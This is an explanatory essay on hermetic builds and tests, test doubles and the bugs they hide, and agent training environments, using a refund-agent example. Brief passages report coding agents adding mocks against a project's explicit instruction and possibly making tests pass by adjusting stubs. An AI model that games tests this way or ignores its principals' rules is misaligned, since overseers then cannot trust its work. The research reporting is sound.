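The shop's engineers can run only a few live refunds, but they can run their own order database and a downloaded copy of the payment package as often as they like. For components like these, some engineers run the real software instead of a test double or a live service, but only in an environment where they have declared every input in advance. Build tools apply this idea most strictly, and Google's engineers also apply it to tests.

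### How Bazel builds a program

Kuefler contrasts Google's build tools with older ones, in which engineers write each step as a script. A script can do anything, including download a file or overwrite one that another script needs, so the tool can't determine which scripts are safe to run at the same time or which it can skip because nothing has changed. Engineers who keep getting out-of-date results learn to rebuild everything from scratch. Bazel gives engineers less freedom. They list what they want to build and what it depends on, and Bazel works out the steps.

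Suppose the refund program consists of a main file and a small library that decides whether two charges are duplicates. A build goes as follows.

1. The engineers declare the program and the library as targets. Each target lists its source files and the other targets it needs. Tools count as dependencies too, so a target written in Java depends on a particular Java compiler.
2. Bazel reads the lists, works out a graph of what depends on what, and turns the graph into actions. An action is a single step, such as compiling the library. It has input files, a command, environment variables (settings that a program receives from the machine it runs on) and the names of the files it will produce.
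3. For each action, Bazel computes a key, *K* = *H*(inputs, command, environment), where *H* is a hash function. If one character of one source file changes, so does the key.
4. Bazel checks whether it already has the output, first on the engineer's machine and then in a remote cache that the whole team shares. If somebody has already run an action with the same key, Bazel can download the stored output and skip the action.
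5. If there is no stored output, Bazel runs the action in a sandbox, a fresh directory that contains only the declared inputs. It keeps the declared outputs and throws away anything else the action wrote there.
6. Bazel uploads the new output to the cache under the action's key.

According to Bazel's page on remote caching, the cache has two parts. One maps each action's key to the names and hashes of its output files, and the other maps each file's hash to its contents. Bazel compares file contents, not dates, so the actions that follow a change may not all need to rerun. VirtusLab's *2.4.3 What Makes a Cache Hit*, from its Bazel guide, gives the example of a programmer who edits only a comment. The compiler reruns but produces an identical file, so the next action's key stays the same and Bazel reuses that action's old output.

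The sandbox exposes inputs that engineers forgot to declare. VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing* shows a one-line step that reads a settings file without declaring it. The step works outside the sandbox, where the file is in the project's folder, but fails inside it with "No such file or directory". Such mistakes seem to have been common even in the tool's own build rules. Bazel (2015) reported that within two weeks of adding the sandbox, the team had fixed almost all of these rules to comply with it.

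Declaring everything a build depends on makes builds faster. Kuefler says that rebuilding an unchanged program takes less than a second. Google's engineers get many of their files from a cache instead of building them. On Linux, the sandbox rarely slows a build by more than a few percent, according to Bazel's documentation.

### Downloads with a checksum

Hermetic builds still use the internet. Tereshenkov (*Accessing external resources reliably with Bazel*, 2026) built three open-source projects, and the builds downloaded files from at least 23 sites, including GitHub, the main Python package site and a mirror of the Linux kernel. Few teams would want to copy all those files into their own source code.

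Bazel solves this by having engineers record the payment package's address and a checksum, the hash of the exact file they expect. If Bazel already has a stored file with that checksum, it doesn't contact the site. Otherwise, it downloads the file, computes its hash and compares it with the recorded checksum. If the two differ, the build fails until somebody changes the recorded checksum. The source code therefore contains a history of every update, and an engineer who goes back to last week's version of the code also gets last week's version of the package.

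A build that checks each downloaded file against a checksum accepts only the right bytes, so a copy on the team's own server is as good as the original. Kuefler recommends keeping such copies for any serious project, because a checksum can't help if the original site goes down.

The rule covers only the downloads that Bazel makes itself. Tereshenkov blocked a download site in Bazel's settings, and Bazel refused to fetch a declared package from it. But a build step that ran the download program wget still got a file from the same site, and failed only when he also switched off the sandbox's network connection.

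### An undeclared compiler

The cache is safe only if the key covers everything that affects the output. Suppose an engineer at the shop writes an action that compiles the refund library with whatever compiler is at /usr/bin/cc, the usual location on Linux. Ana has version 12 of the compiler, which has a bug that makes the library turn some $40 refunds into $39.99. Ben has upgraded to version 13 to avoid the bug.

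| | Ana's machine | Ben's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Same | Same |
| Command | Run /usr/bin/cc on the source file | Run /usr/bin/cc on the source file |
| Environment variables | Same | Same |
| Compiler (undeclared) | Version 12 | Version 13 |
| Key | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Output if the action runs | Faulty library | Correct library |
| Library the engineer gets | Faulty, built here | Faulty, from the cache |

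Ana builds first, and Bazel uploads her library under the key 7f3a. When Ben builds, Bazel computes the same key and downloads Ana's library, so his new compiler never runs. Even if he deletes every file on his machine and rebuilds, he will get the same library because the bad entry is in the shared cache. If he had built first, Ana would have received the correct library, built by a compiler she doesn't have. The result depends on who built first, which developers are unlikely to check.

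The sandbox doesn't prevent this. It puts only declared files in the action's directory, but a command that gives a full path, such as /usr/bin/cc, can still read other files on the machine. Bazel's page on remote caching lists this problem among its known issues. Declaring the compiler as an input, like a source file, fixes it. The compiler's hash then becomes part of the key, so Ana and Ben get different keys and Ben's build runs his own compiler. Having Bazel download one fixed compiler for everybody is better still, because both engineers then get the same library.

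VirtusLab's *2.3.1 Hermeticity* points out that a cache miss only wastes time, whereas a false hit gives everybody who shares the cache a wrong result. jmmv.dev (2025), a software engineer's blog, describes a more complicated case involving glibc, a library that most Linux programs use. Developers' machines have version 2.28 and production has 2.17. One part of a program always builds on the developer's own machine, and the result goes into the shared cache. The release system then uses that result, every check passes, and the program crashes in production because it needs a newer glibc than production has. The post's preferred fix is to install several versions of the library on every machine and have each build use a declared one. It warns that this is difficult because compilers tend to use the system's own copy.

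### Nix

The package manager Nix makes this kind of mistake much harder. Eelco Dolstra began developing it in 2003 as a doctoral student at Utrecht University. Nix keeps each package in its own directory, whose name includes a hash of everything used to build the package. The hash covers the source code, build script, compiler and libraries, along with everything used to build those. Versions 12 and 13 of a compiler therefore have different directories, and a program's build instructions must specify one. If Ana and Ben used Nix, their libraries would be in different directories, and neither engineer could receive the other's by accident.

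Nix's sandbox is stricter than Bazel's. By default on Linux, it hides the machine's ordinary programs, so a build step that looks for /usr/bin/cc finds nothing there. It also cuts off the network, except for steps whose author has declared the hash of the result in advance. Bazel accepts downloads with a checksum too, but Nix's default settings allow no other network access.

This strictness takes work. Engineers have to describe all their tools and libraries in Nix's own language, and they often have to patch programs that look for a library in the usual place. Bazel is easier to adopt because a team can begin with the compilers already on its machines and tighten the rules later, but this flexibility also allowed the false cache hit.

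### What Bazel asks of tests

Bazel is a possible precedent for closed agent environments, though its designers took a firm position only on builds. The *Test encyclopedia* in Bazel's documentation says that tests should be hermetic, meaning that their results should depend only on declared files, on things Bazel has built from those files, and on resources that the test system keeps constant. Otherwise, programmers can't be sure that their own change made a test fail.

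The same page adds, "Currently, such behavior is not enforced." A test can contact an outside service because the sandbox leaves the network on unless an engineer blocks it for that test or changes the default. Bazel's *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default* introduced the option to change the default. An engineer can also label a test "external" to declare an outside dependency, but the label only stops Bazel from reusing the test's old results. The shop could use Bazel for every build and still test against a mock, a private server or the payment company itself.

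Hermetic tests do have an advantage in Bazel, though, because Bazel can skip a test whose inputs haven't changed. VirtusLab describes an example at Canva, which makes design software. Canva's integration tests all used one shared set of storage containers, which engineers started before each run. The tests became flaky when the containers were overloaded, and they all had to run again on every build, which often took more than 50 minutes. The engineers then had each test start its own containers inside Bazel's sandbox, which let Bazel reuse the results.

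### Google's hermetic servers

Google's engineers had to work out separately how to make tests of large systems hermetic. A single request to a product such as Gmail passes through many servers. In their 2012 post on the Google Testing Blog, Narla and Salas describe how to design a self-contained server that can run on one machine. Engineers must be able to set the addresses of the other servers it calls when they start it, so that a test can point it at private copies. It must include its own static files. If it uses a data store, engineers must be able to replace that with data files or an in-memory version.

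A test starts all the real servers on one machine, sends a request as a user's browser would, and checks the response. Engineers put a fake or a mock on any connection the request shouldn't use, so that they notice if the request uses it. Narla and Salas admit that the tests take longer, because every server has to start first, and that an in-memory store can hold far less data than the real one.

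In *Continuous Integration*, another chapter of the Google book, Tannenbaum describes two benefits of hermetic tests, determinism and isolation. If a hermetic test fails, the cause is almost certainly a change in the program or the test, although random numbers, the clock and the order in which servers finish their work can still vary. Isolation keeps faults in production from breaking the test and faults in the test from harming production. This matters most for unreviewed code, which Google doesn't want connecting to its live systems.

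The approach can work at a large scale. One of Google's advertising teams starts about 400 servers from scratch to test each proposed change. Google Takeout, which lets people download their data, ran as several differently configured services. Almost every night, settings added for one service stopped another from starting. The Takeout team began creating a temporary private environment for each service and checking that its servers started properly before accepting any change. This prevented 95% of server failures caused by bad configuration and halved the number of failed nightly releases. A mock would not have helped, because it doesn't use the server's configuration. But Takeout's end-to-end tests, which fetched data from other Google products, still used live services, and the team ran them every two hours, after changes had gone in.

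Google also began requiring hermetic tests in its main system for testing every change. Graves writes that when TAP replaced the previous system, it accepted only hermetic tests that it could build from a single version of the code and run on the company's test machines within a time limit. This rule protected the fast checks that every engineer relied on. Most unit tests qualified but most larger tests didn't, so Google kept the old system for years to run the tests that TAP didn't accept.

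Google (2023) described a more general system at a software-testing conference in Dublin. Engineers define a test's environment as a set of components, and the team that owns each service supplies and approves its component. If the refund service depends on an accounts service, the refund engineers include the accounts team's component instead of writing a fake. The system starts the components in sandboxed containers, on one machine if it's large enough, and destroys them after the test. Each test starts clean, and engineers can safely send requests, such as payments, that would be dangerous to repeat on a shared system.

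But starting a complicated environment can take 10 to 30 minutes. Google's engineers reduce the wait by replacing slow components with test doubles, keeping a stock of environments already running, or replaying saved responses. Sometimes they relax the hermetic requirement and let a test use a shared environment or even production. Data is also a problem, since a private copy of Google Earth could need terabytes of maps. The talk says that the approach significantly reduced flakiness but gives no figures.

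Google can tell its accounts team to supply a working component, but the shop can't ask the same of the payment company.

### Agent environments built this way

Agent environments use hermetic methods most in coding tasks. Docker starts each container from an image, a stored copy of a file system that Docker can identify by its hash. Sharing the image, and not just the recipe for building it, gives everyone the same starting point, because a recipe may install newer packages each time. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work released in 2025, supplies each task as an instruction, a container and a set of tests.

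Coding suits this method because the container can hold the real software. If an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source program, the image can include the program, its compiler and its tests. Nothing needs a test double unless the program contacts an outside service.

Websites are harder to make hermetic. WebArena, a 2023 benchmark from a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents a private shop, a discussion forum, a software project site and a system for editing web pages. The researchers built these with open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. The project site runs GitLab, which many companies use, so an agent that learns to use it has learned real software. Nobody outside Airbnb can run Airbnb's site this way. REAL, a 2025 benchmark from the company AGI Inc., instead uses purpose-built replicas of 11 popular websites with fixed data. These are also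 hermetic, but they are fakes, so their fidelity depends on how much of the original the builders noticed and copied.

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to train agents on tools that change things, such as by creating a record or deleting a file. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* reports that more than 75% of the tools in existing training sets only look things up. The researchers think this is partly because the more interesting real tools need accounts, registration and a server to run on.

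Shi and colleagues rewrote real tools as local programs. They collected more than 1,000 published tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, extracted each tool's code, and had a language model turn it into a Python function that runs without the original service. The model also wrote tests for each function. It first tried to reproduce everything the original tool did. If the function failed its tests, the model could simplify the inner workings, as long as the tool still accepted the same requests and returned answers in the same format. Shi and colleagues discarded any tool that still failed after several attempts, along with environments in which every tool was trivial.

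Because the tools are ordinary code, the same request on the same data gives the same answer, and a record the agent deletes stays deleted. This also made longer tasks possible. The average example in the resulting training data has 5.47 tool calls, compared with 1.74 to 2.75 in three earlier sets, and many more of the calls depend on the result of a previous one. Models trained on the data did better on three tool-use benchmarks than models trained on the earlier sets, and in some cases matched or beat their developers' official instruction-tuned versions.

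These results are stronger evidence about the value of complex tasks than about fidelity. The rewritten tools are fakes, and because simplification was allowed, some do less than the originals. The language model that wrote each function also wrote its tests, so any misunderstanding of the original is likely to appear in both. Graves makes this point about human engineers, who often write mocks of services they didn't build and only partly understand. The benchmarks also rely largely on simulated tools, so they don't measure how the agents would do with the original services.

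### The refund task as a hermetic environment

The shop's engineers can now build most of the refund task from real software. They put everything in one container image, identify the image by its hash and run it without a network connection.

| Part | What runs in the container | Real or double |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The database program the shop uses, at a fixed version, with a saved copy of the kettle order | Real software, invented customer |
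| Payment package | The payment company's own package, fixed by checksum | Real |
| Payment service | A small program that keeps a ledger and starts with two $40 charges | Fake |
| Email | A mail server that stores messages and sends none of them on | Real software, with delivery switched off |
| Clock | A fixed date, an hour after the double charge | Double |

The engineers use the same payment package as the live agent, but have set it to send requests to the ledger program. If the package rejects a badly formed refund request, the agent sees the real error message. With the stub, the engineers had to guess which requests the package would reject. The ledger also lets them test the lost reply fairly, which they couldn't do with the stub.

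After each trial, the grader can check the ledger and the stored mail, whereas with the stub it could check only the agent's calls. The engineers then throw the container away and start the next trial from the same image. When the payment company publishes a new version of its package, the engineers can make a second image that differs only in the package version and its checksum, and run the same 128 trials on both. If the agent does worse on the new image by more than chance would explain, they know the package is responsible.

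The ledger program is still a fake. It will refuse a second refund while the first is pending only if the engineers added that rule after their live attempt, and it will keep giving the same refusal even if the payment company later changes its rules.

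## Which bugs test doubles hide

The shop's engineers based their fake ledger on their understanding of the payment service. If that understanding is wrong, the refund agent can succeed in all 128 trials and still mishandle real complaints. People who favour test doubles and those who favour real services disagree about how often this happens and whether careful engineers can prevent it.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a small case in which mocks hid bugs. Weber built a program that uses a language model to suggest exam grades, and an AI coding assistant wrote all the code. Four features passed the full test suite and then failed in use. All four failures occurred at a boundary with outside software, such as the browser or the language model, where the tests had used mocks.

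In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger set of failures, in which two systems each worked as specified but didn't work together. They didn't check whether engineers had tested with doubles, so their cases show only what a double could hide.

### Six kinds of hidden bug

A test double can hide a bug when its author misunderstands the real service. Spark, a program for processing large data sets, often reads files from HDFS, which stores them across many machines. Spark's code required every file size to be zero or more, but HDFS reports a size of −1 for compressed files, so jobs that read compressed data failed. A Spark engineer who wrote a stub for HDFS would probably have given each file an ordinary size, such as 2,048 bytes. The test would then have passed, because the stub and the check would have rested on the same mistaken belief about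 file sizes.

A double can also become wrong when the component it replaces changes. Graves points out that if the engineers who own a service can't see a test that mocks it, they get no signal that their change has made the test wrong, and the test keeps passing. One failure that Tang and colleagues studied began with a code change that stopped preserving letter case. A double written before the change would have kept preserving it. Doubles can be old, since most mocks date from the first version of a test and stay as long as the test does, according to *Mock objects for testing Java systems*.

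Configuration is harder to cover because a double usually ignores the settings of the system it replaces. Flink, which processes continuous streams of data, can run on machines allotted by another system, YARN. In one failure, Flink calculated its share of memory and processors from one group of settings while YARN used another, so YARN couldn't provide what Flink requested. When Weber and colleagues first moved their grading program to a server, the set-up garbled a secret value by treating part of it as a variable to fill in. None of their local tests had revealed this problem.

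Doubles also tend to respond instantly, which hides problems that appear under load. Flink requested containers from YARN (a container is a share of one machine's memory and processors) and sent another request every 500 milliseconds until it had enough. YARN could supply a few containers in that time, but not many. When Flink needed many, each new request repeated everything still outstanding and added more, until thousands of requests overloaded YARN. With a stub that supplied every container at once, Flink would have stopped after the first request.

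Then there are inputs that nobody planned for. Three of the four failures in the grading program were of this kind:

- A limit on the length of replies cut off the language model's answer, and the feature produced empty output without reporting an error.
- Another feature overwrote data destructively, but only when the model returned an empty reply.
- A plot in a student's notebook was too large for the model's API to accept.

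An engineer could write a stub for any of these situations in a few lines, but only after thinking of it.

Finally, some behaviour arises only when components run together. In one outage, a retired Google monitor reported that the User-ID system was using zero resources. The quota system, which limits how much each service may use, took zero as the expected load and cut the User-ID system's allowance. The outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. A test of the quota system with a double for the monitor would probably have supplied a realistic figure, and a test of the monitor with a double for the quota system would have checked only that a figure arrived. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) studies a related failure, in which a fault spreads from one component to another and keeps reproducing itself. Testing each component alone can't reveal such a loop.

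### Hyrum's Law

Engineers can follow a service's documentation exactly and still build a misleading double. According to Hyrum's Law, once a service has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its visible behaviors, including those its owners never promised. Graves concludes that even testing every promise in the specification would miss part of what users rely on.

Kafka, which carries streams of messages between programs, numbers each message. The numbers usually go up by one, and Spark's code assumed they always did, but Kafka sometimes skips numbers. A fake Kafka that uses a simple counter never skips one, so tests that use it would miss this bug.

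A program can also come to depend on a double's accidental behavior. The shop's fake ledger is a list in memory, so it shows a refund as soon as the agent requests it. Suppose the real service takes a minute to show a new refund. If the agent's request gets no reply, it lists the charges again, as the engineers want it to. In the fake, a missing refund always means that the request failed, so an agent trained there learns to request it again. With the real service, repeating the request may produce two refunds.

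### How the risk grows with the number of doubles

Few engineers would keep doubles as poor as the two in Graves's example, which are each 10% accurate. But the same formula, 1 − *f*^*k*, gives uncomfortable results even for good doubles. Here *k* is the number of doubles and *f* is the chance that each one is right.

| Number of doubles | Each 99% accurate | Each 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
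| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 400 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The last row shows the number of servers that one of Google's advertising teams starts for each proposed change. If the team replaced all of them with doubles, 99% accuracy would be far too low.

Errors in test doubles probably aren't independent. An engineer who doesn't realize that services can reply late will write ten stubs that all reply immediately. If ten doubles are each 95% accurate, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40% if their errors are independent, 5% if they are always right or wrong together, and 50% if no two are ever wrong together. Errors with a common cause therefore lower the chance that at least one double is wrong.

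It is also unclear what "accuracy" means. It could be the share of a service's functions that the double reproduces. By that measure, a stub for two of the payment package's roughly 200 functions is about 1% accurate, even though it may be right about everything the shop uses. It could instead be the share of requests that the double answers correctly. A double that is right for 99% of requests still hides the bug that costs the shop money if the other 1% are refunds that are already pending. The chance of an error also grows with the number of requests, so a program that sends 50 independent requests to such a double has about a 40% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer.

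The formula depends on the probability that a double is right about everything that matters to a given program. Engineers can't measure that without comparing the double with the real service, and Graves uses 10% only as an illustration. A wrong double also doesn't always hide a bug, because the shop's code may handle a refused refund properly even if no test has ever produced one. The formula leaves out failures like Google's quota outage, which came from interactions between services. It is useful for showing how quickly small inaccuracies add up, but not for estimating how many bugs a particular team should expect.

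### What field studies have measured

Researchers know more about when developers use mocks than about what the mocks miss. *To Mock or Not To Mock?* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2017) examined the tests of three open-source Java systems and one commercial one. It counted any double that a test created with Mockito, a popular mocking framework, as a mock. A quarter of the 4,419 test classes contained at least one mock, but developers mocked fewer than 7% of the 38,313 dependencies in those tests.

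The researchers then classified 2,178 of the dependencies by hand. Developers had mocked about 70% of the databases, web services and other external dependencies, 36% of the objects that hold a program's business rules, and only 7% of Java's own libraries. In a survey of 105 developers, about 82% said they always or almost always mock web services. Mocks in the four systems were therefore most common at the outside boundaries where Tang and colleagues found failures.

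Developers know about this weakness. The lead developer of one system told Spadini and colleagues that the team doesn't mock a connection when testing the connection itself, because "we wouldn't know if it actually works". Another could not remember ever finding a bug by using mocks. Survey respondents complained that it is hard to keep a mock consistent with the real class, and one wrote that developers are "always guessing" that what they mock will keep working that way.

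Mocking is still very common. *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (Ahmed, Opu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Xiao and others (2024) in which 66% of the Apache Software Foundation's Java projects relied on a mocking framework. Ahmed and colleagues also analysed 25,302 Stack Overflow questions about mocking and found that those about HTTP requests and responses were more likely than most to go unanswered. Programmers seem to have trouble imitating web services, which are also what they most often replace with mocks.

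Tang and colleagues read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services and attributed 11 of them (20%) to interactions between systems. These incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. Because the public reports gave few technical details, they also searched the bug records of seven open-source systems, including Spark, Flink, YARN, HDFS and Kafka. They sampled 360 serious issues that mentioned at least two of the systems and found 120 interaction failures among them.

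Unit tests don't run a system together with the other systems it depends on. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests covered another system that Spark depends on, and each of those tests used one fixed version of it. A project can therefore have many integration tests and still never check the connections between systems where failures occur.

No published study appears to have measured how many bugs engineers miss because of test doubles. Such a study would need a set of bugs that had reached users, the tests that passed beforehand, and a second run of those tests with real services in place of the doubles. Tang and colleagues left out failures that engineers had found during testing, so their figures can't show what share of bugs escapes. Trenk and Bly's account of Google's mock-heavy tests contains no figures. Mocks hid the bugs behind the four failures in the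 grading program, but those failures come from one project with one developer.

### Mocks written by coding agents

The question has become more pressing because AI agents now write many tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a project's code) made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories. All the repositories used Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained configuration files for coding agents. Of the commits, 48,563 listed an agent as an author or co-author. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

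Part of this difference comes from which projects agents work in, since projects differ in how much they mock. Hora and Robbes therefore also compared agents with other authors inside the same repositories. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference they call negligible. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which they call a small effect.

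Hora and Robbes looked for new names in the test code that contained words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". When they checked 100 of the detected commits by hand, 94 did add a double. But a commit counts once whether it adds one stub for an email service or replaces every object in the program, so we can't tell from the figures whether agents mock too much within a test. Human-written commits used fakes in 57% of the repositories, compared with 32% for agents' commits, but agents had made far fewer commits and so had fewer chances to use each kind of double.

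The study shows that agents add doubles somewhat more often, but not that their tests are worse, because Hora and Robbes left the quality of the mocks to future work. They counted a mock of a payment company, which may be the right choice, the same as a mock of the function that compares two charges, which probably isn't. One project instructs its coding agent, "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Agents had still made five commits to that project that added mocks, and two of them didn't seem to fall under the exception.

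Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of test doubles written by coding agents in *Executable but Unfaithful*. They removed the doubles, and the checks on how the program used them, from 165 test suites for Java and Python projects and had three agents write new ones. When the agents finished within the time limit, almost all of their tests ran and passed, but their stubs often differed from the originals. On a score that penalizes both missing and superfluous stubs, the agents averaged 69% in Java and 49% in Python.

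Six language models that wrote the Python doubles in a single attempt, without running anything, averaged 68%. Running the tests and revising their work helped the agents write tests that passed, but it did not help them write stubs that matched. This may be because an agent can make a test pass by adjusting the stub.

Ning and colleagues scored the agents' stubs against developers' reference tests, so the scores don't measure fidelity to a real service. A stub can differ from the reference without being wrong about the service. They had also removed the real dependencies' code, so the agents had to work out their behaviour from the program that used them. The shop's engineers are in much the same position with the payment company, except that they can read its documentation and send it a request.

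### Would better doubles solve the problem?

Supporters of doubles reply that badly maintained doubles are to blame. Graves largely agrees, and writes that unfaithful and outdated doubles mostly stop being a problem if the team that owns a service also supplies a fake of it. HDFS's developers, for example, know about the −1 and can update a fake whenever they change the real system. Teams that have to write their own doubles can use contract tests to find where those doubles behave differently from the real service.

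The figures from Tang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many failures this reply covers. Of their 120 failures, 61 involved data passed between two systems, such as names, formats and file properties, and another 13 came from using the other system's API in an unsupported way. A faithful double could in principle have exposed most of these 74 failures (62% of the total), although for Flink's repeated requests it would also have had to imitate YARN's delays. Another 30 (25%) involved configuration. In 18 of those, one system silently ignored or overrode a setting, which a double that doesn't use the real configuration can't reveal.

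Running the real systems together can also reveal such problems. Tang and colleagues built a tool that does this for Spark and Hive, a system that stores data in tables. The tool exposed 15 new discrepancies, nine of which the developers have acknowledged. For load and unplanned inputs, engineers can write a stub that responds slowly or cuts off its reply, but they usually have to learn about the problem some other way first.

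Doubles also expose some bugs, because they can produce rare errors on demand. Ning and colleagues describe a payment program that tries up to three times if the bank's service times out. In a faulty version, the program doesn't stop after a success, so a timeout followed by a successful payment leads to an unnecessary third request. A test that checks only the program's final answer passes because the payment went through, but a mock that produces the timeout and expects exactly two requests catches the extra one.

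Some bugs get past a test suite for reasons unrelated to test doubles. The most serious defect in the grading program was that changes to one exam appeared in another. Weber and colleagues traced it to a hidden assumption about how the program identified questions, not a mocked boundary. The developer found the bug while using the program, after several hundred tests and an automated check of the interface had passed.

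## Checking a test double against the real service

Supporters of test doubles answer the criticism that doubles hide bugs by recommending that programmers compare each double with the real service and repeat the comparison as the service changes. Some methods of comparison need help from the people who run the service, while others need only an account on it. Most work best when engineers know in advance which requests a program will send, and with an AI agent they usually don't.

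### Running the same checks on both

Trenk and Bly recommend contract tests, which run the same checks on the real service and its fake, to catch drift between the two. One of their examples is a database function that saves an item under an ID. If the real function returns an error when the ID already exists, the fake must return one too.

Suppose the shop's engineers write four checks for the first version of their fake ledger. Each check starts from a kettle order they charged twice to a company card.

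| Check | Real payment service | Fake ledger, first version |
|---|---|---|
| List the charges | Two charges of $40 | Two charges of $40 |
| Refund one charge | Accepted, marked "pending" | Accepted, marked "complete" |
| Refund the same charge again at once | Refused | Accepted |
| Refund $50 on a $40 charge | Refused | Refused |

The second and third rows show the engineers what to fix. Running the checks on the real service is slow and requires a few orders and fees, but Trenk and Bly point out that only the owners of a fake need to do this. By repeating the checks every week, the engineers will notice within a week if the company changes one of these four rules. The agent's 128 trials still use only the fake.

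A contract test can correct wrong beliefs only about cases already on the list. An engineer who has never heard of pending refunds probably won't write the third check.

### Contracts that the caller writes

Companies with many services often want each service's team to find out when a change would break somebody else's program. Graves describes consumer-driven contract tests, a growing approach outside Google. The consumer is the program that sends requests, and the provider is the service that answers them. Pact is a public tool for this kind of testing.

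1. The consumer's programmers write a test in which Pact plays the provider. They specify each request and the reply they expect. In an example from Pact's *Provider Testing*, a request for user 123 succeeds and a request for user 999 gets "not found".
2. The test runs the consumer's code against these replies, and Pact saves the requests and replies in a file, which is the contract.
3. The consumer's team publishes the contract, usually on a server called a Pact Broker.
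4. The provider's programmers write code that sets up the data each request needs, such as a database that contains user 123 but not user 999.
5. Pact sends the saved requests to the real provider and checks its replies against the contract.

The two teams never have to run both systems together. The contract covers only the behaviour that some consumer uses, so the provider's team can change everything else. If the team removes something a consumer needs, its own tests fail. This solves the problem Graves raised about outdated mocks.

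But according to Pact, the provider's team has to set up the verification and write the code that prepares the data. A payment company is unlikely to do that for one shop. Google doesn't use these tools internally, which Graves attributes to its heavy use of protocol buffers, a format for messages between programs.

One team at Google built something similar. Wuttke (2016), in *What Test Engineers do at Google*, describes an old system whose end-to-end tests needed many running servers. He first tried to split the tests into smaller ones, but the code was too tangled. He then tried to mock the services that each test didn't need, but these belonged to a network of more than 200 services and changed too often. In the version that worked, programmers test each request to another service with a mock. A second test sends the same data to the real service's code for handling that request, to check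 that the mock is realistic. According to a reply in the comments on Google's blog, Pact strongly influenced the tool.

Wuttke reports that the new tests found bugs as effectively as the end-to-end tests and took about 3 minutes instead of 30. The tests with mocks were never flaky. He gives no bug counts, and the result comes from one team, but it is rare evidence that mocks can work as well as real servers in tests when engineers check the mocks. The team still ran the end-to-end tests occasionally to catch incompatible configurations between services. The idea took a day to demonstrate, but Wuttke and another engineer needed a year to build a tool that others could use.

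### Record/replay

With record/replay, engineers copy the real service's replies instead of writing their own. Graves calls it Google's most popular way of checking that a double for a whole server behaves like the original. Google records the replies during a larger test and replays them in a smaller one.

1. After engineers merge changes into the main code, the larger test runs in record mode. It uses the real services, and a program between them and the system under test saves every request and reply. Google keeps this test running continuously, and it saves new recordings only when it passes.
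2. While an engineer is working on the next change, and again before merging it, the smaller test runs in replay mode. The same requests now get the saved replies, and no real service is involved.
3. If the change makes the program send a request that matches nothing in the recording, the test can't pass. The engineer has to run it in record mode to make a new recording.

With this order, the slow and less reliable test doesn't hold up every change, and the recordings stay fairly recent. Engineers still have to decide how often to record so that the data doesn't go stale, according to Google's conference talk on hermetic environments.

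The hardest part is the rule that matches a new request to a saved one. Suppose the payment package puts the time and a random ID in every refund request. No new request would exactly match a saved one, so the rule has to ignore both fields. But if it also ignores the amount, a request for $400 will get the saved reply to a request for $40, and the test will hide the kind of bug it should catch. Order matters too. The tool that Wuttke's team built ignored the order of items in a list, which works "practically always" according to the reply in the comments. Under this rule, a list of the kettle charges matches a saved list of the same charges in a different order.

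A service that keeps state is also hard to replay, because identical requests can have different correct replies. For example, an agent may list a customer's charges before and after a refund. An ordinary program usually sends its requests in the same order every time, so the replay can return the saved replies in order. An agent's lookups vary from trial to trial, so a replay that only counts requests could show the refund too early or too late.

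### Failing loudly

A fake doesn't have to support everything the real service can do. Trenk and Bly recommend that it "fail fast" when a program uses an unsupported feature, by raising an error so the engineer knows the fake is unsuitable for this test.

The alternative is a fake that returns a wrong result for requests it doesn't support. Suppose the shop's fake ledger can refund only whole charges, and the agent tries to refund $10 of a $40 charge for a late delivery. If the ledger ignores the amount and refunds the full $40, the grader will count the ledger's error against the agent. If the ledger returns "accepted" but records nothing, the agent will tell the customer about a refund that doesn't exist.

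When an ordinary test requests a partial refund that the fake ledger doesn't support, the error ends the test and a programmer reads the message. An agent reads the message and tries something else, which might be a full refund. The ledger therefore also needs to report the unsupported request to the engineers, so that they can discard the trial or extend the ledger. The message also shouldn't look like a refusal from the payment company, or an agent in training may learn that partial refunds are impossible.

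### Mocks from production data

Engineers can also record a program while customers are using it. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) presents RICK, a tool that monitors chosen functions in a running Java program. RICK saves each function's inputs and output, along with its calls to other objects and their replies. It then writes tests that run the function with the saved input and replace the other objects with mocks that return the saved replies. Each test checks the function's result, the values it passes to the mocks, or the number and order of its calls to them.

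Tiwari and colleagues tried RICK on a route planner, a program for analysing graphs and a tool for PDF files. It generated 294 tests for 128 functions, and 154 of the tests (52.4%) fully recreated the conditions RICK had recorded in production. The researchers also interviewed five professional developers, who all thought production data was useful for making realistic mocks.

RICK mocks only the program's own objects, not those from outside packages. The shop could use it for its own small payment interface, but not for the payment company's package. Tiwari and colleagues also say that RICK is weak on rare cases, because it can reproduce only the behavior it recorded. If no customer phoned about a refund before writing to the shop that month, none of the mocks will reject a refund because another is pending.

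### When an agent makes the requests

All of these methods work better when engineers can list a program's requests in advance. An ordinary program's requests change mainly when a programmer changes the code, so a new recording after each change is enough. An agent may phrase a search differently in every trial, so a new recording may not match the search in the next trial.

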